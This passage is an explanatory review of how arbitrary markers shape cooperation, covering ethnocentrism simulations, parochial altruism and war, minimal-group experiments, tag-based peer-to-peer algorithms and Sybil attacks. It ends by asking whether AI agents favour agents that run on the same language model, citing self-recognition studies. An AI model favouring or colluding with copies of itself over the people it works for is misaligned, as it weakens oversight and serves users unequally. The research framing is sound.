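At the end of a typical run, agents that help everyone make up about 13% of the population, and refusers about 9%. Agents that help everyone do much better early on. In a later set of 50 runs of the model, they led the early stages in 16, ethnocentric agents led in 16, and neither had a clear lead in the other 18. Ethnocentric agents pulled ahead in all 50 after about 300 periods, when the grid filled up and regions of different colours met. Until then, most agents had only neighbours of their own colour, and both strategies help those neighbours.

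One explanation is that ethnocentric agents exploit the helpers across the border. Another is that ethnocentric agents keep refusers out better than helpers do, so refusers take ground from helpers and ethnocentric agents then take that ground from refusers. The payoffs at a border make both plausible. The table gives the chance of reproducing for an agent on each side of a border between two regions of different colours, when each agent has two neighbours from its own region, one from the other region and one empty site.

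| Who meets at the border | Cost 1, benefit 3 | Cost 2, benefit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agent and helper of everyone | 19% and 15% | 17% and 12% |
| Ethnocentric agent and refuser | 16% and 12% | 14% and 12% |
| Helper of everyone and refuser | 15% and 15% | 12% and 15% |

When helping takes less from the helper, agents that help everyone do as well as agents that help no one at the border between the two groups, and better farther inside, so they should be able to keep their territory. Only ethnocentric agents clearly beat them.

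Runs that left out some of the strategies led to the same conclusion. Without ethnocentric agents, agents that helped everyone made up 84% of the population and kept refusers to a small minority. Without agents that helped everyone, ethnocentric agents made up a similar share, 89%. When only these two strategies competed, ethnocentric agents outnumbered agents that helped everyone by more than five to one. Direct exploitation therefore seems to be the main cause at the standard cost, although researchers have argued for both explanations.

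Refusers may matter more when helping has a higher cost. In the last row of the table, helpers lose to refusers at the higher cost, which fits the fall to 14% when Hammond and Axelrod doubled the cost and hid the colours. But refusers did not take over when the benefit was lowered to 1.5, which gives the same cost-to-benefit ratio. The size of the payoffs relative to the 12% starting chance therefore probably matters as well as the ratio.

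Ethnocentric agents outcompete the others without making the population better off. The grid supported about 1,700 agents when every agent helped everyone, and about 1,600 when every agent was ethnocentric. The difference is small because most neighbours share a colour, so ethnocentric agents still help most of their neighbours.

Their victory also depends on the game. In the snowdrift game that Zhang and colleagues simulated, agents that helped everyone could displace ethnocentric ones.

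### When markers reduce cooperation

If relatives meet often enough, natural selection can favour helping everyone, and markers then let agents withhold this help from some. García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014), in *Evil green beards*, studied populations that varied in how strongly similar agents tended to meet. When this tendency was weak, they found the usual green-beard cycles, in which carriers of a tag cooperate for a period and then defect. When it was strong, agents used tags to withhold help from those who did not share them. They call these "evil green beard cycles", although the harm lies in refusing help that agents would otherwise have given.

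For example, suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that agents meet their own type half the time and a random member of the population otherwise. Helping everyone can then evolve without any marker, because rb is 1.5, which is greater than c. In a population of red agents that all help everyone, each gets 2 per encounter.

A blue mutant now appears that helps only blue agents. It receives help in every encounter but gives it in only half of them, so it averages 2.5 and spreads. When blue agents make up half the population, they average 2.25 and the red agents 1.25. A red agent that refused to help blue partners would average 1.5, so refusal spreads among the reds too. If all the reds adopt it, neither agent helps the other in a quarter of encounters. Cooperation recovers once one colour has taken over, but if its members have drifted back to helping everyone, another colour can invade.

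Many earlier models could not have shown this, because they left out agents that help everyone. In the models by Traulsen and Nowak and by Antal and colleagues, an agent either helped those with its own marker or helped nobody. Without markers, cheats always do better in such a model, so markers can only appear to add cooperation. The simulation by Riolo and colleagues had the opposite problem, because it forced identical agents to donate to each other, which hid the threat from cheats within the group.

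A simulation can therefore show whether a marker helps or hurts only if it includes all four strategies and a comparison without markers, as Hammond and Axelrod's does.

### Parochial altruism and war

Refusing to help an outsider saves effort or resources, but fighting one is dangerous. Hostility that puts the attacker at risk therefore needs a separate explanation. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed that such hostility evolved together with generosity towards one's own group. They simulated 20 groups of 26 people to roughly match the conditions they think early foragers lived in. Each person inherited two traits separately, one for altruism and one for parochialism, meaning hostility to other groups.

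| Type | Contributes to own group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

A contributor gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02, which all 26 group members share, so the contributor gets back less than 0.001. In peaceful contact, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026. Parochial altruists lose by contributing, miss the gains from peaceful contact and risk death in war, so they do worst within any one group.

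Each generation, every group meets another. The more parochial members either group has, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the chance is 20%. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills a fraction of the losing group's survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference, or half of them in this example. The winners' children then move in to fill the empty places.

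In Choi and Bowles's model, neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. Tolerant altruists make their group richer, but groups grow only by conquest, so the extra wealth doesn't give them more descendants than other groups. Parochial non-altruists miss out on peaceful contact and won't fight, so they gain nothing from the hostility they cause. When the traits occur together, groups with many fighters defeat groups with few and take their land. Most of the benefit goes to other parochial altruists, because they are common in the winning groups. Choi and Bowles checked whether self-protection explained this result and found that nearly all fighters would have had more children by switching to another type.

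The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could move from the peaceful state to the warlike one in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

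Whether this happened in human history depends on how common and how deadly war was. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the frequency of war emerged from the model, and in the warlike state war killed 3.6% of the population each generation. They compare this with an estimate for early foragers that is more than three times as high, so the estimate could be three times too high and still leave enough deaths. But the estimate, from earlier work by Bowles, is based on archaeological remains and studies of recent societies, and anthropologists disagree about how well such evidence represents people who lived before farming. A total number of deaths also doesn't show how often one group replaced another. That may matter more, since parochial altruists became less common in the simulation when winners killed fewer civilians, when groups were larger or when more people migrated.

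Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found genes for either trait and that upbringing can redirect or override parochialism. Their model also offers little evidence about whether markers resist cheats, because everyone in it knows who belongs to which group and an enemy can't pose as a member.

### What decides between refusal and attack

The option to refuse to help outsiders is enough to produce favouritism where neighbours are relatives, but an option to attack them would not automatically produce hostility. Suppose an ethnocentric agent on Axelrod and Hammond's grid could reduce a neighbour's chance of reproducing by giving up some of its own. If the neighbour was competing for a vacant site next door, the attacker's offspring or its relatives' offspring might get the site instead. If the whole population competed for each vacancy, unrelated agents that had given up nothing would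 get most of the benefit, as with the harming green beards discussed earlier.

By fighting together, a group can win land that a single attacker could not. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the winners' children get the losers' land, while peace brings gains from contact with outsiders. If conquest brought no land, or if the losers survived to keep it, parochial altruists would still face the risks of fighting and lose trade, and selection would remove them.

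## Why do people favour those who share an arbitrary marker?

Psychologists can produce favouritism in an afternoon by giving people a meaningless label, whereas it took many generations to evolve in the simulations by Axelrod and Hammond and by Choi and Bowles. The psychologists' experiments can help to show what people expect from a stranger who shares their label, though they can't reveal how favouritism evolved.

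### Tajfel's minimal groups

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether people would discriminate between groups that had no history of conflict and nothing to compete for. In the first experiment, summarized in Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen in a Bristol laboratory. The experimenters told each boy privately that he was, for example, an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", but they had assigned the labels at random. In a second experiment, they told each boy that he preferred the paintings of either Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky.

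Each boy then worked alone and divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group. He could not give any to himself. He divided the money by choosing one column from a printed grid, and the experimenters designed the grids to separate motives. The table shows five of the 13 columns from one grid, for dividing money between a member of the boy's own group and a member of the other.

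| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to own group's member | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Points to other group's member | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

A boy who wanted the most points for his own group, or the most from the experimenters in total, would choose the last column. A boy who wanted to be fair would choose the equal split in the middle. Only a boy who wanted his group to be ahead had a reason to choose a column to the left of the middle. The first of these gave 12 points to the member of his own group and 11 to the member of the other, so his own group's member got one point less than in the equal split but finished one point ahead.

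Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, reported that the boys favoured their own group. The difference between the two groups' payouts influenced their choices most clearly. Their own group's profit had some effect, and the total payout had no significant effect. But the boys rarely made extreme choices, and Tajfel thought they were compromising between loyalty and fairness.

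### Identity or expected reciprocity?

Tajfel and John Turner explained these choices with social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to and so want those groups to compare well with others. In the laboratory, the boys belonged only to the group they had been assigned, and they could make it look better only by giving it more points than the other group. This explains why they would accept fewer points for their own group if that put it further ahead.

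Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called bounded generalized reciprocity. People in a lasting group often help one member and later receive help from another, as when friends take turns hosting parties. Anyone known for refusing to help may stop receiving it. Yamagishi argued that people bring this expectation into the laboratory and apply it even to meaningless groups.

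In Tajfel's experiment, each boy's earnings depended on what the others gave him, so the boys may have favoured their own group because they expected its members to do the same. If members of a group all favour one another, each of them gains. In 1993 Yamagishi and three colleagues repeated the procedure but promised some participants a fixed payment, which other people's choices could not affect. Those participants did not favour their own group.

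The expectation may even change which game people think they are playing. In Yamagishi's theory, as Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues explain in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, people treat a conflict of interest with a fellow member as if their interests were aligned, and expect the other to do the same. In the deer-and-hare game described earlier, hunting the deer is the better choice if the chance that the partner will join in is more than one in three. A label that raised a hunter's estimate of that chance from 25% to 40% would therefore change the hunter's best choice from hare to deer, even if the experimenter had assigned the labels by coin toss.

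### When the partner doesn't know

The two theories make different predictions when a participant knows the partner's group but the partner doesn't know the participant's. The participant can still make their own group better off by favouring a fellow member, so social identity theory gives no reason for favouritism to disappear. Yamagishi's theory predicts that favouritism will disappear, because the partner can't regard the participant as a member who let the group down.

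*Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* describes an experiment with 89 participants. Each moved second in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, after learning that the first player had cooperated. They favoured members of their own group only if both players knew each other's group. Since participants already knew their partner's choice, expecting more cooperation from a fellow member can't explain the favouritism, but concern about reputation can.

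An earlier experiment with 73 participants also found no favouritism when people believed that their partner did not know which group they belonged to. However, samples this small could easily miss a weak preference. The results also don't show whether people care only about their reputation within the group or also care, less strongly, about what outsiders think of them.

### Larger samples

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 estimates from experiments on cooperation. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with outsiders. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with a fellow member would cooperate more than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time. This effect is small to medium, so a label would be a poor guide to what any one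 person will do.

The differences between experiments mostly supported Yamagishi. Favouritism was stronger:

- when the players' earnings depended on each other's choices than when one player simply divided money;
- when both players knew each other's group than when only one did;
- when the players chose at the same time than when one moved first.

People still slightly favoured fellow group members when dividing money with recipients who could do nothing in return. Social identity theory explains this more easily, although people might also be following a habit they learned in real groups, even where it brings no benefit. Balliet and colleagues also found that the difference in cooperation came more from extra cooperation with fellow members than from hostility to outsiders.

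Other evidence suggests that identity matters as well. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton of four decades of minimal-group studies. Discrimination was stronger when experimenters presented group assignment as chosen instead of random, or reminded people of loyalty, and weaker when they emphasized equality. A sense of shared fate also increased discrimination, but both theories would predict that.

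Most of these participants were students in rich countries, and the effect may differ elsewhere. A 2014 comparison found more favouritism in the United States than in Japan, where much of the research on Yamagishi's theory took place. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) used webcams to track people's eyes as they chose. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that favouritism towards minimal groups appeared in all 20 countries, but its strength varied.

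Results for nationality were more uniform. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country, from another country or of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree in all 42 countries, whether their decisions were public or private. That they did so in private suggests reputation isn't the only cause. But nationality isn't an arbitrary label, since compatriots usually share a language, laws and many habits.

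### How markers help people coordinate

Labels outside the laboratory often do give information about the people who carry them. In 2003 the anthropologists Richard McElreath and Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson published a model of how a style of dress or speech could become informative. They accepted the argument about false beards and doubted that such markers could direct altruism, but proposed that markers help people find partners who follow the same social norms.

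In their model, two people who meet do better if they share a norm. They cannot see each other's norms beforehand, but they can see each other's markers, and they tend to meet people who share their marker. People copy those who do well, and some move between neighbouring groups.

Suppose people share a day's catch either equally or according to effort, and wear either red or blue. Partners get 1.5 each if they follow the same sharing custom and 1 each if they don't. In the first village, 90% of people share equally and 90% wear red. In the second, 10% share equally and 10% wear red. Within each village, people who wear red are no more likely to share equally than those who wear blue.

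If the two villages mix completely, 82% of people will either share equally and wear red or share by effort and wear blue. Colour now predicts custom well, although nobody intended this. The next table shows what people with each combination of colour and custom earn on average.

| Chance that a partner is random and not of the same colour by choice | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
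| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| 0% | 1.41 | 1.09 |

People with the usual combinations do better if they can choose partners by colour, so others copy them more often. In the last row, one round of copying in proportion to payoff raises the share of usual combinations from 82% to about 85%. This increases the advantage of choosing by colour, which raises the share further.

This process fails if people copy their clothes from one person and their customs from another. With these numbers, the link between colour and custom would weaken if more than about one person in ten did so. In simulations where only some people moved at a time, McElreath and colleagues found the same two requirements: people must often learn the marker and the norm together, and they must meet others with their own marker often enough.

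The villages can start out looking similar. In one simulation, 80% of people in one group and 70% in the other started with the same marker, but each group still ended up with its own norm and its own marker.

As in the deer hunt, a cheat has nothing to gain, so McElreath and colleagues expected markers to be reliable even if they were easy to copy, unlike an accent that protects a group because it is hard to fake.

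Their model also predicts that markers will indicate norms most reliably near the borders between groups. Deep inside a territory, nearly everyone has the same norm, so a marker adds little information. A 1977 study of material culture around Lake Baringo in Kenya suggested such a pattern, but McElreath and colleagues considered the data inadequate to test the prediction properly.

### Circles and triangles

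Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested this idea by letting people choose their own markers. They divided each population of ten players into two halves. In both halves, players chose A or B and earned more by matching their partner. Two players who both chose A got 41 points each in one half of the population but only 21 in the other, and for B the payoffs were reversed. Players who failed to match got 1 point.

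The experiment had 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Every player chose A or B, and also a circle or a triangle.
2. One random player from each half moved to the other. Nobody knew who had moved, and the experimenters never told players which half they were in.
3. Each player asked either for a partner of the same shape or for any partner from the same half.
4. The players met and collected their points.

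The shapes had no effect on the payoffs and meant nothing at the start. In some populations, players kept the shape they had chosen. In others, the experimenters replaced it with a random shape before players chose partners.

Where players kept their shapes, the shapes gradually came to predict behaviour. A player who had just earned 41 points with, say, A and a triangle tended to stay with both. When that player moved, the combination moved too, as the villagers' colours and customs did. By the last five rounds, 87% of players were asking for a partner of the same shape. Where the experimenters randomized the shapes, the shapes did not predict behaviour, and players asked for the same shape about half the time. Players who kept their shapes earned an average of 27.5 points a round, compared with 20.8 for the others.

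Asking for a partner with the same shape was free, so indifferent players might also have done it. Efferson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which players paid 1 point if they got a same-shape partner. The fee was worth paying if having such a partner raised the chance of a 41-point match, rather than a mismatch, by more than 2.5 percentage points.

| Version of the second experiment | Did shapes come to predict behaviour? | Asked for the same shape in later rounds |
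|---|---|---|
| Players could change shape | Yes | 55–60% |
| Players kept their first shape throughout | No | 15–25% |
| A and B paid the same in both halves | No | 15–25% |

A player with a permanent shape could learn to choose B after moving but could not show it. In the last version, everyone soon settled on A, so shapes could not help predict players' choices. The few players who still paid may have slightly preferred their own shape.

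Efferson and colleagues call the requests in-group favouritism, but these requests differ from what Tajfel measured. Their players were looking for the partner most likely to earn them points, whereas the boys in Tajfel's study were dividing money between other people. The experiment is good evidence that people learn to use an informative marker, but much weaker evidence about whether they will make a sacrifice for someone who shares it.

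### When a marker carries a reputation

A marker can also become informative if people remember how its carriers have behaved. *Tag-based indirect reciprocity by incomplete social information* (Masuda and Ohtsuki, 2007) studied players who had markers and could sometimes see one another's strategies. Defecting was best when strategies were never visible, and cooperating was best when they were always visible. Between these extremes, players that helped only others with similar markers were the most likely to evolve.

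In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, Masuda (2012) lets the marker stand for a group's past conduct, which it does not do in the previous model. Players in a donation game know the personal reputation of everyone in their own group, but they judge an outsider only by the reputation of the outsider's group. Observers then rate the donor as good or bad, and observers from other groups apply their rating to the donor's whole group.

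Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and everyone helps recipients in good standing. A member who stops helping saves 1 per encounter. Insiders soon refuse to help this member in return, but outsiders keep helping, because one person can't change the reputation of a very large group. The member therefore loses 3 only in encounters with insiders. Refusing leaves the member worse off if more than a third of encounters are within the group, or in general if b times that share is greater than c.

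Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of behaviour and rules for judging others. The stable combinations in which members of a group always helped one another led to three outcomes. The payoffs below assume that half of all encounters are between members of the same group.

| Help to outsiders | Average payoff | How people judge a refusal to help outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | Insiders and outsiders condemn it unless the other group has a bad reputation |
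| Half the time | 1.5 | Insiders excuse it if the other group has a bad reputation, but outsiders do not |
| Never | 1 | Insiders approve of it |

In the last case, members condemn one another for refusing to cooperate with a fellow member but not for refusing to cooperate with an outsider. When Masuda required everyone to use the same rule for all encounters, only full cooperation was stable.

That conclusion depends on everyone having the same information. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012), people share opinions only within their own group, and favouritism is stable even with a single standard. A mistake can leave one group thinking badly of someone whom another group thinks well of. Members of the same group agree about who deserves help, so misunderstandings arise mostly between groups.

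Favouritism can arise between arbitrary groups even when the only difference is that players find it easier to tell members of their own group apart. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019), simulated players learn from experience how others are likely to act. They can return a fellow member's cooperation to the right player, but they confuse cooperative outsiders with less cooperative ones.

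### What makes an empty marker informative

The coordination experiments and the reputation models suggest different ways a meaningless label can acquire meaning. In the coordination experiments, people already differ in some hidden way that matters to their partners, and they can change their markers as their behaviour changes. A label that an experimenter assigns at random and fixes for the session can't become informative this way.

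An arbitrary marker can come to predict how people will treat one another, even if its carriers are no more generous than anyone else. People who share the marker will help each other more if they expect help from each other and worry about disappointing each other. The meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues suggests that this happens to a modest extent. The marker predicts this help only while both sides know they share it and believe it matters.

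In a donation game, people also need a reason to return help rather than just take it. McElreath and colleagues think punishment often provides one. Suppose a group fines any member 2 for refusing to help another member. A member then loses 1 by helping and 2 by refusing, so members do best by following the norm, and a marker can help them find others who follow it. The cooperation depends on the fine rather than the marker. An outsider who copied the marker and left before anyone could collect the fine would still gain 3 from every member who helped.

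## Can markers work where anyone can create new identities?

To fine or expel a member who refuses to help, a group must be able to recognize that member later. In a peer-to-peer network, where computers exchange files directly rather than through a central server, anyone can disconnect a computer and bring it back under a new name.

### Free riders in file sharing

Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, depended on its users to offer files but did not require them to. Adar and Huberman sampled its messages for 24 hours in *Free riding on Gnutella* (2000) and found that almost 70% of users shared nothing. Among those who shared, the top 1% provided nearly half of all responses to searches. As in the donation game, sharing brings the giver nothing in return, and it uses some of their bandwidth.

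*Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine, 2005) reported that Gnutella's performance was getting worse, although other measurements from the same period found less free riding than before. File-sharing networks stayed popular anyway, Hales suggests, because a minority sharing good files can serve everyone.

### From tags to links

In Hales's earlier simulation, agents played only with others that had the same tag. For computer networks, Hales replaced the tag with a node's list of links. (A node is one computer in the network, and its neighbours are the nodes it has links to.) The resulting algorithm, SLAC, has four steps:

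1. Each node deals with its neighbours and records how well it does.
2. It compares its result with that of a node chosen at random from the whole network.
3. If the other node did better, it drops all its own links, copies the other's links and behaviour, and adds a link to the other node.
4. After copying, it has a small chance of changing its behaviour at random. It has a chance ten times as large of replacing all its links with a single link to a random node.

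In an example network of six nodes, A, B and C cooperate and are linked to each other. E and F also cooperate, but they are linked to each other and to D, which defects. In Hales's simulation, the payoff was 1.9 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation and almost nothing for the other outcomes. The table shows each node's average payoff as the nodes copy one another.

| Stage | A, B and C | D | E | F |
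|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E compares itself with A and joins A's group | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |
| F compares itself with D and starts to defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D and F compare themselves with B and join its group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D does best at first, but it loses one victim and turns the other into a defector. The comparisons could have happened in a different order. If A had met D early, for example, A would have copied D's defection but also moved to D's group, leaving B and C unharmed.

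Hales started every node as a defector and allowed each up to 20 links. Cooperation still reached 99%, and larger networks took no longer to reach it, even beyond 100,000 nodes.

Hales also simulated file sharing. Each node divided a capacity of 100 searches per period between making its own searches and answering those of others. A node that received a search had a 40% chance of finding a match. When nodes divided their capacity at random and never changed, they averaged 49 searches and 20 matches. A single node could get more matches by searching more, but the network could get more only if nodes spent more of their capacity on answering. With SLAC, the average rose above 30 matches. At a 40% success rate, this means nodes were answering at least 75 searches each and making at most 25.

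### Keeping the network connected

SLAC produced cooperation by splitting the network into separate groups. In *Friends for Free*, Hales and Arteconi (2005) found that the largest group had only about 150 nodes, however big the network was. So although a node could trust its neighbours, it couldn't reach most of the network through them.

Their revised algorithm, SLACER, drops each old link with a probability of 90% instead of always. A node with 20 links therefore keeps about two of them when it moves, though new links may then replace them. Keeping these few links was enough to connect almost all nodes in networks of 2,000 to 64,000 nodes, mostly through chains of cooperators. Starting from universal defection, SLACER took at most about 40 cycles longer than SLAC to reach 98% cooperation, with each node comparing itself with another about once per cycle. But nodes that keep more old links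 are slower to get away from defectors. Cooperation averaged about 80% when nodes dropped 70% of their old links, and about 60% when they dropped 50%.

Hales and Arteconi also replaced half of the nodes with defectors in a single cycle, and high cooperation returned within a few cycles. However, the new defectors followed SLACER like the other nodes, so they began to cooperate when cooperators were doing better.

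### Cheats that ignore the algorithm

A real cheat has no reason to copy a cooperator's strategy along with its links. In the six-node example, D could have copied B's links and kept defecting, for a payoff of 1.9 from each new neighbour. Hales expected the worst threat to SLAC to come from nodes that repeatedly found cooperative groups, exploited them and moved on, but did not test SLAC against them.

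*Greedy Cheating Liars and the Fools who Believe Them* (Babaoglu, Arteconi and Hales, 2007) later tested nodes that lied for their own gain and nodes that tried to destroy cooperation. Some of the liars improved certain measures of performance. The network kept a reasonable level of cooperation when a limited number of nodes tried to destroy it.

*Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation* (Griffiths, 2008) measured how much damage permanent cheats do when agents can't change their neighbours. The cheats accepted donations but never gave any. The simulation used tags and tolerances, like that of Riolo and colleagues, but each of the 100 agents interacted only with 49 fixed neighbours.

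Griffiths then made each agent remember whether its neighbours had recently donated or refused, and become more tolerant if they had mostly donated. For example, if half of an agent's neighbours always donated and the others never did, its tolerance would rise by half, from 0.02 to 0.03.

| Share of cheats | Donation rate with tags alone | Donation rate with tags and observation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
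| 0% | 62% | 95% |
| 5% | 18% | 69% |
| 10% | 16% | 61% |
| 20% | 17% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Five cheats in 100 agents eliminated about 70% of donations with tags alone, but only a little over a quarter with observation. The method doesn't identify cheats, and a cheat in a generous neighbourhood also benefits from the extra tolerance. Observation also raised donations when there were no cheats, so part of the improvement is unrelated to them.

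The exact figures are uncertain. Two nearly identical settings, both with 10% cheats and about half the network as neighbours, gave donation rates of 61% and 74%. The 62% in the first row is also far above the 8% that Shutters and Hales later found under similar rules with free mixing. In a large network, an agent would observe a much smaller share of the other agents. When Griffiths cut the neighbourhood to 5% of the network, with 10% cheats, the donation rate was 38% with observation and about 15% with tags alone.

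### The Sybil attack

Griffiths fixed the number of cheats, but in an open network one cheat can create many identities. Suppose a network has 90 honest users and stores three copies of each file on computers chosen at random. If an attacker has 10 of the 100 identities, the chance that it holds all three copies of a given file, and so can delete the file, is below 0.1%. If it creates another 900 identities, the chance rises to about 75%.

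Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted authority, a large network can't prevent one user from posing as many, except under unrealistic conditions. Users in such a network can test strangers directly or rely on other users to vouch for them.

A direct test must demand something that one computer could not do for two identities at once. Douceur considered three such demands: replying quickly, storing a large amount of unique data, and solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. But the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, so an attacker with 100 times that computer's resources can pass it for 100 identities at once. The tester must also test all identities at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use the same computer for one identity after another.

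Vouching does not remove these limits. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker that gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. The problem can also get worse if honest users test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest users, an attacker with one weak computer could present a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten. Each group would vouch for the identity it had tested, and everyone would accept all 100.

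### Why cheap identities defeat exclusion and rare markers

In the earlier example, where help is worth 3 and members detect a cheat in 20% of encounters, a cheat that stays until the group expels it collects 15 on average. If a new identity is free, the cheat can come back at once and keep collecting 3 per encounter, so better detection makes no difference.

A new identity would have to cost at least 15 to make cheating under new identities unprofitable. Honest newcomers would bear the same cost and, gaining 2 per encounter, would need eight encounters to come out ahead. If members detected cheats only half as often, the required cost would rise and newcomers would need 16 encounters. The group can lower this cost without making cheating profitable only by detecting cheats better or by giving newcomers less help until they have proved themselves.

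Rare markers also lose their protection. In the models by Traulsen and Nowak, a new group of blue helpers could grow because mutation usually took a long time to produce a blue cheat. A cheat with 100 identities can carry 100 markers at once and be present in each new group from the start. If SLAC divided 64,000 nodes into groups of 150, a cheat would need only about 430 identities, or 0.7% of the total, to have one node in every group.

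SLAC is also vulnerable because nodes choose whom to copy by comparing themselves with random nodes. If one party controlled 91% of the identities, 91% of these comparisons would be with its nodes. It could claim to be very successful, and honest nodes would then copy its links and its defection.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What limits fake identities | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
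| Certified identities | An authority issues one per person or machine | Everyone must trust the authority |
| Resource tests | Each identity needs its own computation or storage | Honest users waste resources, and rich attackers can still have many identities |
| Entry costs | Each new identity must pay or contribute first | Honest newcomers pay before they benefit |
| Social links | Trust must pass through someone the group already knows | Newcomers without connections get little help |

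*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. Some networks rely on an authority implicitly. One storage system that Douceur discusses based identities partly on internet addresses, which a central body allocates. A change in how computers get their addresses could weaken the system's security, even if nobody changed the system.

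Storage tests have an advantage over other resource tests because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data, and so can catch an attacker that passed the first test by reusing its disk. However, the test works well only if the data fills most of each computer's storage, which leaves little room for anything else.

Entry requirements work only if newcomers can't easily fake meeting them. Dial-up computer bulletin boards often required users to upload files before they could download any, and some users got around this by uploading random text.

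Social links can limit what fake identities gain without preventing people from creating them. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) describes a system in which peers sign records of the work others have done for them and use these records to decide whom to trust. A cheat can create any number of identities that vouch for one another, but they connect to honest peers only through a peer that has done real work. If that peer has done 50 units of work, the fake identities behind it can obtain at most 50 units of trust in total, however many there are. In experiments, the system isolated selfish peers even when they made up half of the network.

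None of these remedies shows that a peer will cooperate. A certificate, like a genuine accent, is no evidence that its owner will help, but it lets the group permanently expel an owner who refuses. Social links are better evidence of likely behaviour, but they are records of past conduct, which tags were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Did anyone use tags in a real network?

As far as the published work shows, nobody has run SLAC or SLACER on a public network. *Applying a socially inspired technique (tags) to improve cooperation in P2P networks* (Hales and Edmonds, 2005) moves from tags to file sharing in three models, all of them simulations. Griffiths and the developers of SLACER used PeerSim, a program for simulating peer-to-peer networks.

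One obstacle is that SLACER needs nodes to report their success, links and behaviour honestly. Hales and Arteconi acknowledged that this might seem to assume the trust they wanted to create, and suggested asking a node's neighbours to confirm its reports. This check fails if the node's owner also controls the neighbours. Security researchers usually assume worse behaviour. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025), for example, defines bad peers as ones that may break the rules in any way.

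## Do AI agents cooperate with agents that share their model?

Two computers on a file-sharing network can run the same program while one owner shares files and the other doesn't. Similarly, thousands of AI agents may run on one language model while working for different people. For the model to serve as a marker, an agent has to identify which others run on it, from their text or from a label, and treat them better than it treats other agents. This makes sense only if agents that run on the model are more likely than others to cooperate in return.

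### Recognizing one's own text

Language models have done badly when researchers simply asked them who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. Every model then picked the author of each text from a list of the ten. They were right 10.3% of the time on one set and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing.

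The models attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. In their written reasoning, they often associated good writing with these families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it believed OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a text itself. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. A score below 90% doesn't by itself show that a model can't recognize its own texts. A model that said "yes" to half of its own texts and a tenth of everyone else's would score 86%, and its answers would still be informative. But the models mostly didn't answer this way. Several almost never said "yes", and those that often said "yes" also claimed other models' texts.

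Researchers find much clearer signals when they look inside models. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and entropy measures how widely it spreads these probabilities. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five models the same 20 prompts and had each model read all the answers. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers, which means it was most confident about what came next. The difference was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and almost absent in those with about 2 billion. A version of Llama without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant showed no difference.

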